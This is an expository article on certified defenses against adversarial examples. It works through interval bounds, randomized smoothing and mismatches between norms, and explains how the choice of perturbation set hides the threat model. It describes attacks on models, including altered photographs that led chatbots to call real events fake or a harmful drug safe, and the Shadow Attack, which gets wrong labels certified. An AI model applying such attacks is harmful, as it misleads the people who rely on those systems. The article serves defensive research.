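# How the choice of perturbation set in certified defenses hides the threat model

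## What a robustness certificate states

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine-learning model's output for a particular input stays the same under every change in a stated set. For a photograph, the set might contain every change that makes each pixel at most slightly lighter or darker. A certified defense is a model that comes with a method for producing such proofs. Researchers first built certified defenses for image classifiers, which assign a label such as "panda" to a picture, and have since extended the idea to other systems, including language models.

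The defender chooses which input changes the certificate covers. The proof does not apply to changes outside that set, but a real attacker can still use them. Two equally rigorous certificates can therefore differ greatly in usefulness, and comparing them requires checking what each set leaves out.

### Attackers and threat models

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. In the textbook demonstration, noise too faint for a person to notice makes a classifier label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. The problem remains after more than a decade of research. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. They then asked commercial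 models whether the events were real. A Gemini 3 model called them fake in every trial, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% of trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%. The attackers had no access to the internals of these models, so they computed the alterations on public image models and relied on the effect carrying over to the commercial ones.

The threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, determines whether such an attack counts against a defense. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes each part, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks in much the same way. The attacker's goal may be any wrong label or one particular label. A malware author, for example, wants a detector to label the malware harmless and gains nothing from the opposite mistake. The usual, pessimistic assumption is that the attacker knows exactly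 how the defense works. Security engineers call this Kerckhoffs' principle. The attacker's capability needs a limit, because an attacker who could do anything could swap the picture for a different one or tamper with the model's weights, and no defense against altered inputs could hold.

Carlini and colleagues also set a rule for attackers who publish. They consider a successful attack useful research, but "not a break of the defense", if its change to the input is small only under a different distance measure from the one in the defender's claim, since the defender never claimed to withstand such changes. The rule is fair to defenders and keeps their claims testable. It also allows a defense to count as unbroken in the literature while a working attack on the same model is public.

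### From tests to proofs

Most defenses come without proof. Their designers run the known attacks and report how often the model still answers correctly. This practice has a poor record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine such defenses from a single conference. Seven appeared strong because their design had the side effect of hiding the gradient, the slope information that an attacker's search algorithm follows, but the harmful inputs still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, staying within the threat model that each defense's designers had stated.

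Two years later, nearly all designers were testing against attacks tailored to their own defense, yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented all thirteen defenses they tried. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used the same approach to circumvent twelve recent defenses for language models. Their attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defenses, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

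An attack's failure to find an adversarial example is weak evidence that none exists. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a handwritten "8" that a small network seemed to recognize robustly. A standard attack with 200 search steps and ten random restarts found no change of the permitted size that altered the label, but an exhaustive search found one that made the network label the image a "2". Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on a model's true robustness, as Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) note in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, and how tight the bound is depends on the attacks available at the time. A proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay in the perturbation set. This appealed to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter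 (2019), who in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* wanted a way out of the "cat-and-mouse game" between attackers and defenders.

### The formula and who fixes its parts

The statement that a certifier proves is short:

**for every x′ in S(x), f(x′) = f(x)**

Here x is an input, f is the model, and S(x) is the perturbation set, which contains every altered version of x that the certificate covers. In most work S(x) is an Lp ball, the set of inputs within distance ε of x, where p determines how distance is measured. Under L∞ the distance is the largest change to any single value, under L2 it is the Euclidean length of the change, and under L0 it is the number of values changed. The same alteration can be small under one measure and large under another.

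The defender chooses the shape of S and its size ε, often by following earlier papers. The model f comes from whoever trained it. The proof usually treats f as an exact mathematical function, while a computer runs a version with rounding errors. The property to be proved, that the label stays the same, is also a choice. Gowal and colleagues treat it as one case of a specification, the formal statement of what a verifier has to prove. Their specifications are linear inequalities over the model's output scores. For a classifier, the inequality requires that no other class ever scores higher than the correct one.

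The point x can come from different sources. In a benchmark, it comes from a test set, and the experimenter knows its true label. In deployment, it is whatever somebody submits, possibly after tampering. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) explains that a certificate is still usable there if the defender reads it in reverse. Suppose the received input has a certificate at radius ε and the attacker moved at most ε away from the clean original. Then the original lies within the ball around the received input, and the classifier gives both the same label. This reasoning requires distance to be symmetric. If an attacker may insert words into a text, the defender has to certify the received text against deletions instead.

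### Bound propagation by hand

One way to prove the formula is bound propagation: computing, layer by layer, limits on what a network can output for any input in S(x). The simplest version, interval bound propagation, keeps one lower and one upper limit for every neuron. A toy network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to carry it out by hand. Let the neurons compute

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)  and  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

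where ReLU replaces a negative number by zero, and let the score be s = h₁ − h₂. The network answers "A" if s is positive and "B" otherwise. At the point x = (0.6, 0.3) the neurons give 0.9 and 0.3, so s = 0.6 and the answer is A.

If each input can move by up to ε = 0.1, the perturbation set is an L∞ ball. The first input lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the second between 0.2 and 0.4. Their sum lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and their difference between 0.1 and 0.5. ReLU leaves both intervals unchanged because neither contains a negative number. The lowest score these intervals allow is the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂, or 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the highest is 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0. Both are above zero, so the answer is A everywhere in the ball, which completes the certificate after about a dozen additions and subtractions.

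With ε = 0.2, the same steps give a sum from 0.5 to 1.3 and a difference from −0.1 to 0.7, which ReLU cuts to 0 to 0.7. The score interval becomes −0.2 to 1.3, which includes negative values, so there is no certificate. Yet the network outputs A throughout this larger ball too. Where x₁ is at least x₂, the score is 2x₂, which never drops below 0.2 here, and elsewhere the score is higher. The interval method fails to certify this because it treats the two neurons as independent. The lowest h₁ requires x₁ = 0.4 and the highest h₂ requires x₁ = 0.8, so no single input produces both. For this network, the method gives certificates only for ε below 0.15, although the label cannot change until ε reaches 0.3.

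In a deep network, the slack can build up from layer to layer until the final intervals are too wide to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues included the intervals in the training objective, so that training also tightened the bounds. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with L∞ changes of up to 8/255, this reduced the verified error (the share of test images with a wrong label or no proof) from 78.22% to 67.96%. That was the best result of its kind in 2018, though about two-thirds of the images still had no usable guarantee.

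### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier and does not examine its internals. It adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value of the input, records the classifier's label for each of many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. This voting procedure is itself a classifier, and the f in the certificate refers to it rather than to the original network.

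Write pA for the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winner stays the same for every change whose L2 length is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. Because pB = 1 − pA in this example, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 can take one value from black to full brightness or shift a thousand values by about 8/255 each.

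An attacker who adds a change δ to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof uses only the fact that 99% of the original cloud gets the label A, so it has to assume the worst-case network, in which the other 1% lies in a half-space straight ahead in the direction of the shift. A's share after the shift is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a change of length 1 leaves A with a share of Φ(2.33 − 2), about 0.63, so A still wins the vote. At length 1.16 the share falls to one half. The calculation doesn't depend on the network's size or architecture, which is why smoothing was the first method to scale to ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories.

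Cohen and colleagues also proved that any perturbation longer than R changes the smoothed label of some network with the same pA and pB. So if the noise is Gaussian and only the two probabilities are known, the largest provable set is an L2 ball. A defender who chooses Gaussian noise therefore also chooses the L2 ball, whether or not Euclidean length has anything to do with the attacker's real constraints.

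In practice, nobody knows pA exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each input to guess the most likely label and 100,000 more to compute a cautious lower limit on pA, so that each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Large radii require many samples. Even if every copy gets the same label, a radius of 4σ takes around 100,000. Zargarbashi and colleagues, who use about 2,000 runs of the model per input, still regard the amount of computation as an obstacle to deployment.

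### Soundness, completeness and abstention

A certifier is sound if every input it declares robust is robust. Interval bounds are always sound in theory. Smoothing is sound except for a small, stated probability of sampling error. A certifier is complete if it fails to certify x only when S(x) contains an input with a different label. In the toy example at ε = 0.2, interval bounds are sound but incomplete.

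Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that complete verification is NP-complete, which in practice means that the worst-case running time grows very quickly with the size of the network. Approximating the radius does not help in general, because unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would find. In 2019, exact methods could handle networks with up to about 100,000 activations. For large models, many robust inputs will therefore go without a certificate.

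Mangal and colleagues distinguish certification during training, during evaluation and at the moment of use. At the moment of use, a system normally abstains on inputs it cannot certify at the required radius. A smoothed classifier also abstains when the vote is too close to call. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit this by pushing the vote towards a tie, which forces abstention at a high rate even inside the radius where the winning label is provably fixed. The certificate remains true, but the system stops giving answers, which may be tolerable for a content filter but probably not for the camera of a moving car.

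Certified accuracy, the usual summary for evaluation, is the share of test inputs that get both the correct label and a certificate at a given radius. A figure for it means little without the radius and norm. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0, but the noise level that worked best for the larger radius cut ordinary accuracy to 44%. Zargarbashi and colleagues report 56% for smoothing at the much smaller radius of 0.14, compared with 35% for a 2023 method that needs only one run of the model.

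### What real attackers may do

A certificate takes the perturbation set S(x) as given. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked where this set comes from. They found that well over fifty papers on defenses used the same rules: the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and may change it by at most ε in some Lp norm. Hardly any of the papers that appealed to security named a system whose attackers work under these rules. Gilmer and colleagues described five alternatives, from the most to the least restrictive, and called on researchers to give at least one convincing scenario for any rules they study in the name of security.

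| Rule set | What the attacker may submit | Scenario from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that no person can detect | None that they found compelling |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match that must get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that must get past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
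| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | Spam; malicious software |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

The empty entry is awkward because the Lp ball fits that row better than any other, but still poorly. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, yet for most images it is a large change in every Lp norm. The pirate's viewers do not mind odd cropping or a thick border as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues also compare how much effort different attacks take. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and never fails.

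Carlini and colleagues concede that Lp balls do not match real threats well, but argue that the problem is worth solving first because a model that fails against small Lp changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Mangal and colleagues likewise call Lp robustness a minimal requirement. The argument is sound, but it only supports using the Lp ball to identify models that are not robust. A certificate shows that a model passed the test inside the ball, which implies nothing about attackers who work outside it.

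Zhang and colleagues describe something close to the scenario that Gilmer and colleagues had not found in 2018, one in which the attacker needs the change to be subtle. A person who asks a chatbot to check a news photograph cannot tell that the model is responding to a different picture, but visible tampering would reveal the deception. The scenario still doesn't quite meet Gilmer and colleagues' strictest rules. The attacker chooses the photograph and the reader has no original to compare it with, so the picture only has to look ordinary. Keeping every pixel value within 8/255 of the original is a convenient way to achieve that, but there are others.

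The formula also does not require f(x) to be correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a classifier that returns the same class with the same confidence for every possible input. It is certified everywhere but useless. A certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label. It does not establish whether the present label is right or whether someone has already altered the input, so an attacker can obtain a certificate for a wrong label.

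The ε in the formula limits the perturbations that the proof covers, but it does not limit an attacker. Zhang and colleagues raised their limit from 8/255 to 32/255 for medicine packaging, where printed text gives a model a second way to recognize the product. At the higher limit, a photograph of an acne drug that causes birth defects passed for a prenatal supplement, and five of six models described the product as safe in pregnancy every time they were queried. A certificate for the original photograph at 8/255 would still have been true, because it would cover only perturbations up to that size.

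## How the choice of norm decides what is covered

For a colour photograph of 32×32 pixels, a certificate at an L2 radius of 0.5 covers an attacker moving one colour value halfway from black to full brightness, but not a change of 3 steps out of 255 to every value. A certificate at an L∞ radius of 8/255 covers a change of 8 steps to every value at once, but not 9 steps to a single one. Both radii are standard in the literature, and neither certificate covers all the changes that the other does.

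### Why Lp balls became the default

Perturbation sets were originally meant to capture changes that a person would not notice, but nobody has a formula for those changes. Mangal and colleagues consider using a second network to decide whether two pictures look alike. An attacker could then fool both networks at once, so the certificate would depend on a network no more reliable than the classifier. Using a norm to measure the distance between the two pictures' pixel values avoids that problem.

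Lp balls also make for short proofs. Suppose a score is linear, w·x + b, with one weight in w for each input value. Its lowest value over an Lp ball of radius ε around x is

w·x + b − ε‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For L∞, ‖w‖q is the sum of the absolute weights, and for L2 it is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. One subtraction gives the exact worst case over every input in the perturbation set. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so certifiers can build on this formula.

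The ball is also convex, meaning that the average of any two images in it is in it too. The set of rotated versions of a photograph is not convex, since averaging an upright photo of a cat with a tilted copy gives a double exposure.

The norm also often follows from the proof technique, whereas a security engineer would start from what the attacker can do. Gaussian noise leads to the L2 ball, and interval bound propagation leads to the L∞ ball because it starts from one interval per input value.

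Rankings reinforce the habit, because two methods are easy to compare when they use the same norm and radius. Mangal and colleagues mention a public leaderboard for certified defenses and a competition for verification tools, VNN-COMP, that tested only L∞ changes. A better certificate for rotations would not have raised a team's score in that competition.

### The threat model in a table caption

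Zargarbashi and colleagues present their main results in a table whose caption lists the dataset, the type of network, r = 0.14, σ = 0.5, α = 0.05, the kind of noise and the number of samples, but not the norm. A specialist will infer L2 from the Gaussian noise and from the example in the text. The text also describes the attacker, who knows everything about the model except the random noise at test time and must keep the change imperceptible. The table represents this threat model only by the value of r.

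The number after the norm probably comes from earlier papers. It matches 36/255, an L2 radius that Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) use for one of their datasets in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*. They say they chose values common in the literature.

The α in the caption belongs to a certificate that Zargarbashi and colleagues propose, which needs less computation but may wrongly approve up to 5% of future inputs on average. The ordinary smoothing certificate in the same table has to hold for each input separately, apart from sampling error. The table marks this difference in a column headed "Guarantee".

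### Converting one norm into another

To find out what a radius covers, let each colour value run from 0 to 1 and let d be the number of values in the picture. Every change δ satisfies

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

For an input with d values, a perturbation's L2 norm is at least its L∞ norm and at most √d times its L∞ norm. The two norms are equal when only one value changes, and the L2 norm reaches its upper limit when all values change by the same amount. An L2 radius of R therefore guarantees an L∞ radius of only R/√d. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, and √3072 is about 55.4, so an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an L∞ radius of about 0.009, or 2.3/255. To cover the whole L∞ ball of radius 8/255, an L2 certificate would need a radius of about 1.74.

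A similar rule applies to the L0 norm. If k values each change by at most 1, the L2 length of the change is at most √k. An L2 radius of 3 therefore covers any change to nine values, or three RGB pixels, but a radius of 0.5 does not cover every change to even one value.

The mismatch grows with image size. A 224×224 colour image, the usual size for ImageNet, has 150,528 values, and the square root of that number is about 388.

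| Change to a 224×224 colour image | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour value from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every value brighter by 1/255 | 1/255 | 1.5 | 150,528 |
| Every value brighter by 5/255 | 5/255 | 7.6 | 150,528 |
| A 10×10 square from black to white | 1 | 17.3 | 300 |

Brightening a whole picture by 5/255, or 2%, is hard to see, but the change has an L2 length greater than 3.0, the radius at which Cohen and colleagues could certify 12% of ImageNet test images. Turning 19 pixels from black to white has the same L2 length. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of pictures that are all the same L2 distance from one original, yet some look much more different from it than others. Adding a white square that covers 0.2% of the picture can produce the largest possible L∞ distance.

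Ordinary image files store values in whole steps. A radius of 0.14, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, allows each value to move by only 0.09 of a step. Brightening every value by one step is a change of length 1.5, so the ball contains no uniform brightening of the file. It does contain a change of one step to about 1,270 of the 150,528 values, or of 35 steps to one of them.

### Why other noise does not help

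The earlier smoothing example, with σ = 0.5 and 99% of the vote, gave an L2 radius of about 1.16, whatever the image size. This implies an L∞ radius of 5.4/255 for a 32×32 image and 0.76/255 for a 224×224 image. Cohen and colleagues left open whether a different kind of noise would work better for other norms.

For p of 2 or more, Gaussian smoothing gives an Lp radius equal to the L2 radius divided by d^(1/2 − 1/p), where d is the number of input values. For L∞ the divisor is √d. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that the largest provable radius shrinks with d at least as fast when the noise for each value is drawn independently from any one symmetric distribution.

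The proof uses a network whose output depends only on the sum of its d input values. Noise with standard deviation σ on each value gives the sum a standard deviation of σ√d. An attacker who moves every value by ε moves the sum by εd, so an ε of the order of σ/√d is enough to carry the sum over the network's threshold. Certification uses only how often each label wins the vote, which is not enough to rule out this network. Uniform noise within a box does even worse, with a limit that falls as 1/d, although it might seem the natural match for L∞.

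A serious counterargument, which goes back to Cohen and colleagues, is that large pictures repeat information across neighbouring pixels, so a classifier can tolerate more noise on them. If σ could grow in step with √d, the L∞ radius would stay constant. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the same small photographs at 8×8, 16×16 and 32×32 pixels, and at a fixed noise level the gain in accuracy did outweigh the loss. But people use high-resolution pictures mostly for tasks that need the detail, and when the task changed from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the L2 radius hardly grew, so the L∞ radius fell by nearly the full factor of seven.

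The L2 norm does not have this problem. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a limit on the L2 radius that scales with 1/√d and with the radius of a ball that holds most of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the ball's radius grows as √d, so the two factors cancel and the limit is about 5σ at any image size. The results of Kumar and colleagues do not apply to certifiers that use more than the vote shares, or to noise that adapts to the input.

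### Small rotations and shifts

Some harmless-looking changes fall outside every Lp ball of useful size. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. They tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift per picture and counted a picture as correct only if the classifier got every one right. Accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10, from 76% to 31% on ImageNet and from 99% to 26% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

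The attack takes no skill, since a single random rotation and shift reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 61%, and the worst of ten random tries reduced it to 20%. Gradient search, which works well inside Lp balls, was much less effective here and left accuracy at 63% because it kept getting stuck. Ordinary camera work produces similar changes, so these failures can occur without an attacker.

Engstrom and colleagues also tested models trained to resist L∞ changes. The CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 80% to 6%, hardly better than the ordinary model's. On MNIST, the resistant model fell to 1.2%, well below the ordinary model's 26%. These models had no certificates, but an L∞ certificate would not have covered the rotated pictures. Training on the worst of ten random transformations and taking a vote over several transformed copies of each picture together raised worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10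 and 56% on ImageNet.

Since then, researchers have built certifiers for rotations. These define the ball over the angle instead of the pixels, so S(x) might contain every rotation of x by at most 10 degrees. Mangal and colleagues count this in favour of Lp research, because the same mathematics works on the new parameters. The argument is fair, but it supports the methods more than the original choice of set. With such a certifier, Jiang and colleagues certified 27.8% of CIFAR-10 images against rotations of up to 10 degrees for a model trained on L∞ changes, and 36.6% for one trained on L2 changes. When they combined rotations of up to 2 degrees with up to 2% shear, they certified 33.2% of images for the L∞ model and 0.0% for the L2 model, which means only that the certifier could not prove robustness for any image.

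### Guarantees for several norms at once

Certifying several balls together, the obvious remedy, is not always possible. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give a simple example where it fails. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which usually matches the label, and many weak features that each lean slightly towards the label. A tiny L∞ change barely moves the strong feature but reverses the lean of all the weak ones, which defeats any classifier that relies on them. An L1 change (L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes) of total size 2 can reverse only a few of the weak features, but it flips the strong one and so defeats any classifier that relies on it. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier has an average error of at least one half over the two attacks, which is no better than guessing.

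A single model can resist both kinds of attack more easily on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, a model trained against L∞ attacks kept 71.0% accuracy under them, and one trained against L1 attacks kept 66.2%. A model trained against both kept 61.1% when the attacker could pick the more damaging attack for each picture, about five points below the 66.2% that was the best possible result. These figures come from known attacks, so true robustness may be lower.

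Tramèr and Boneh also found that defending against a union of perturbation sets can leave a model vulnerable to blends of them. Their model for L∞ noise and rotations kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one. When the attacker could split the budget between them, for example by using half the rotation and half the noise, accuracy fell to 56.0%. On MNIST, allowing the split lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. A blended change belongs to neither set, so separate certificates for each set would not cover it. Blending L∞ with L1 noise helped the attacker much less.

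Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, produced the first networks with useful proofs for all l_p norms with p ≥ 1 at once. Their method certifies only an L1 ball and an L∞ ball, then uses geometry to derive guarantees for the norms in between. Where a network is linear, its decision boundary is flat, and a flat boundary that misses both balls also misses everything between them. With their CIFAR-10 radii of 2 for L1 and 2/255 for L∞, the two balls alone contain an L2 ball of radius 0.037. Including the space between them raises the L2 radius to 0.125.

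Croce and Hein certified 35.4% of CIFAR-10 images and 79.2% of MNIST images against L1, L2 and L∞ changes together. For ten other training methods on CIFAR-10, the certified share was between 0% and 2%. Known attacks succeeded on only about half the images for some of those methods, so many uncertified images may still have been robust. Croce and Hein's method also lowered accuracy on unmodified images to 53%, from 77% for a plainly trained network.

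Jiang and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer methods and different radii, larger for L2 and L∞ but smaller for L1. Their CIFAR-10 results show how little a certificate for one norm implies about another:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, L∞ 8/255 | Certified, L2 0.5 | Certified, L1 1.0 | Certified, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
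| L2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| L∞, then L∞ and L2 together | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

The conversions help explain the low entries. The corners of the L∞ ball are an L2 distance of 1.74 from its center, more than three times the radius the second model was trained for. In the other direction, an L2 change of 0.5 can move a single value by 127 steps, while the first model was trained for 8. A paper that reported only the 56.5% would be accurate, but its readers could not tell that another entry was zero.

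### Edit distance for malware detectors

Lp distances make even less sense for computer programs. A program file is a sequence of bytes, and increasing a byte's value by one may produce a completely different instruction. Hamming distance, which counts substituted bytes, is better but handles insertions poorly. Inserting one byte at the start of a file shifts every later byte by one place, so the two versions differ at almost every position. Edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions, treats this as a single edit.

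*RS-Del* (2023) applies smoothing to this set. The method deletes bytes at random from many copies of a file and combines the detector's predictions on them by vote. In a case study on malware detection, it had higher certified accuracy at every radius than an earlier method that covers only substitutions, when it deleted bytes at the same rate as the other method masked them. Its edit-distance ball also contains the other method's Hamming ball, so using the more realistic set did not weaken the guarantee in this case.

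A certificate that covers up to r edited bytes still covers only a ball with a fixed radius. An attacker can get outside it by adding r + 1 bytes of unused data, which takes almost no effort. Gilmer and colleagues point out that malware authors can alter their code in a vast number of ways without changing what it does, and that some viruses already carry an encrypted payload. Encrypting a 100,000-byte payload under a new key changes about 99,600 of its bytes, and a radius large enough to cover that would probably make the detector useless. Gilmer and colleagues do see some value in imperfect detectors whose features are hard for the attacker to change. On that view, a better perturbation set would be based on how much effort a change takes the attacker, which the number of edited bytes estimates poorly.

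### Certified accuracies on a common scale

Published figures are easier to compare when converted to a common unit. The last two columns of the table below show, in steps of 1/255, the largest change each perturbation set allows to a single colour value and the largest equal change it allows to all values.

| Result | Set | Certified accuracy | One value | All values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein, CIFAR-10 | L1 2, L2 0.1 and L∞ 2/255 | 35.4% | 255 | 2 |
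| Jiang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 36.3% | 8 | 8 |
| Jiang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L2 0.5 | 56.5% | 127 | 2.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L1 1.0, L2 0.5 and L∞ 8/255 | 29.3% | 255 | 8 |
| Cohen and colleagues, ImageNet | L2 0.5 | 49% | 127 | 0.33 |
| Cohen and colleagues, ImageNet | L2 3.0 | 12% | 255 | 2.0 |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues, ImageNet | L2 0.14 | 56.1% | 35 | 0.09 |

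The most recent figure, 56.1% from 2026, is almost the same as the 56.5% for CIFAR-10, but it covers uniform changes only one twenty-fifth as large, on a task with a thousand categories instead of ten. It is higher than the 49% that Cohen and colleagues reached in 2019, but its radius is less than a third of theirs. None of these comparisons shows which method is better.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also report that 70.1% of images received a certificate, whether or not the label was right. Since only 56.1% were certified with the right label, about one certificate in five was for a wrong label, even with no attacker involved.

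## Altered images certified under the wrong label

A deployed classifier computes its certificate around the image it receives. If an attacker has already altered that image, the perturbation set surrounds the altered version. The original may lie well outside the set, and then the proof does not cover the attack that took place.

### Clean images and received images

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) presents an early certified defense for deep networks. It gives one result for test images with a known label and another for received images, where only the network's own prediction is available. Both results use the same computation. The second relies on the reverse reading from the first section, so it covers only originals within ε of the received image. Wong and Kolter add in parentheses that the network "could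 still be predicting the wrong class" for received images.

The toy network from the first section can produce such a case. It classified (0.6, 0.3) as A, and interval bounds proved that label for changes of up to 0.1 in each input. If an attacker changes the input to (0.6, −0.3), the sum of the inputs is 0.3 and their difference is 0.9, so the score is −0.6 and the label is B. When each input can again move by 0.1, the sum lies between 0.1 and 0.5, the difference between 0.7 and 1.1, and the score between −1.0 and −0.2. The score is always negative, which proves the label B throughout the new ball. Both certificates are correct, but someone who receives (0.6, −0.3) sees only the certificate for B.

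The certified balls around two inputs with different labels cannot overlap, since a point in both would need two labels. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that two inputs certified at ε with different labels are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, the point halfway between them would lie within ε of both. By the same argument, inputs certified at different radii must be at least the sum of the radii apart if their labels differ.

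An attacker has to change an image more to get a wrong label with a certificate than to get a wrong label alone. Suppose a system abstains whenever it cannot certify an input at radius r, and the attacker starts from an image that it labels correctly and certifies at r. A change of up to r cannot alter the label. A change between r and 2r may produce a wrong label, but the system will then abstain. Only a change larger than 2r can produce a wrong label that is certified. Leino and colleagues build this abstention into the network as an extra output. On MNIST, their network labels 63% of test images correctly with a certificate at an L2 radius of 1.58, so an attacker has to change one of those images by more than 3.16 to get a wrong label certified. Turning ten of the 784 pixels from black to white is just enough to exceed that distance, though it won't necessarily produce a wrong label with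 a certificate.

Theorem 1 in the position paper by Cullen and colleagues states that the existence of a certificate does not show whether somebody has attacked the input. Their example is the constant classifier from the first section. It gives its one class a probability of 0.75, which at σ = 0.5 gives every image, clean or altered, a certified radius of 0.34. Papers usually describe a certificate as a bound on the distance to the "nearest adversarial example", which is correct only if the input's current label is correct. Researchers can assume this on academic benchmarks because the true labels are provided.

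The theorem follows directly from the definition of a certificate, but "no information" is slightly too strong. A certificate of radius r rules out every original within r that had a different label. A small radius might also be a warning sign. Wong and Kolter found that the MNIST images their network mislabelled tended to lie closer to the decision boundary than the others. Cullen and colleagues accept that altered images may tend to get smaller certificates, but call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. The heuristic fails if attackers can produce large certificates on purpose.

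### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that altered images can be certified under the wrong label. Their method, the Shadow Attack, replaces the usual hard limit on the norm of the change with penalties on three things that people notice: abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, a large average shift in any colour channel, and changes that affect red, green and blue unequally. The resulting changes look like soft shading, with some areas a little lighter and others a little darker. Their L2 norm can be very large because small changes across many pixels add up, as they do when a whole photograph is brightened almost imperceptibly.

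The Shadow Attack also targets the certificate itself. Randomized smoothing computes the radius from the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, so the attack searches for a change that makes nearly all the noisy copies get the same wrong label. The resulting large radius is correct. A defender who treats the radius as a sign of trustworthiness assumes that strong agreement comes from a clear, unaltered image, and the attack breaks that assumption. In one example, a photograph with a certified radius of 0.13 received a wrong label with a radius of 0.24 after the attack.

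On images where the smoothed classifier did not abstain, the attack always found a certified wrong label when it could change the three colour channels separately, and 98.5% of the time when it had to change them equally. The radii varied more:

| Dataset | Noise level σ | Mean radius, natural images | Mean radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
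| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images had larger radii than the natural images on average across their models and noise levels. That holds for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the natural images had clearly larger radii at the two higher noise levels. A stronger ImageNet attack may have been possible, since this one tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels per image to save computation.

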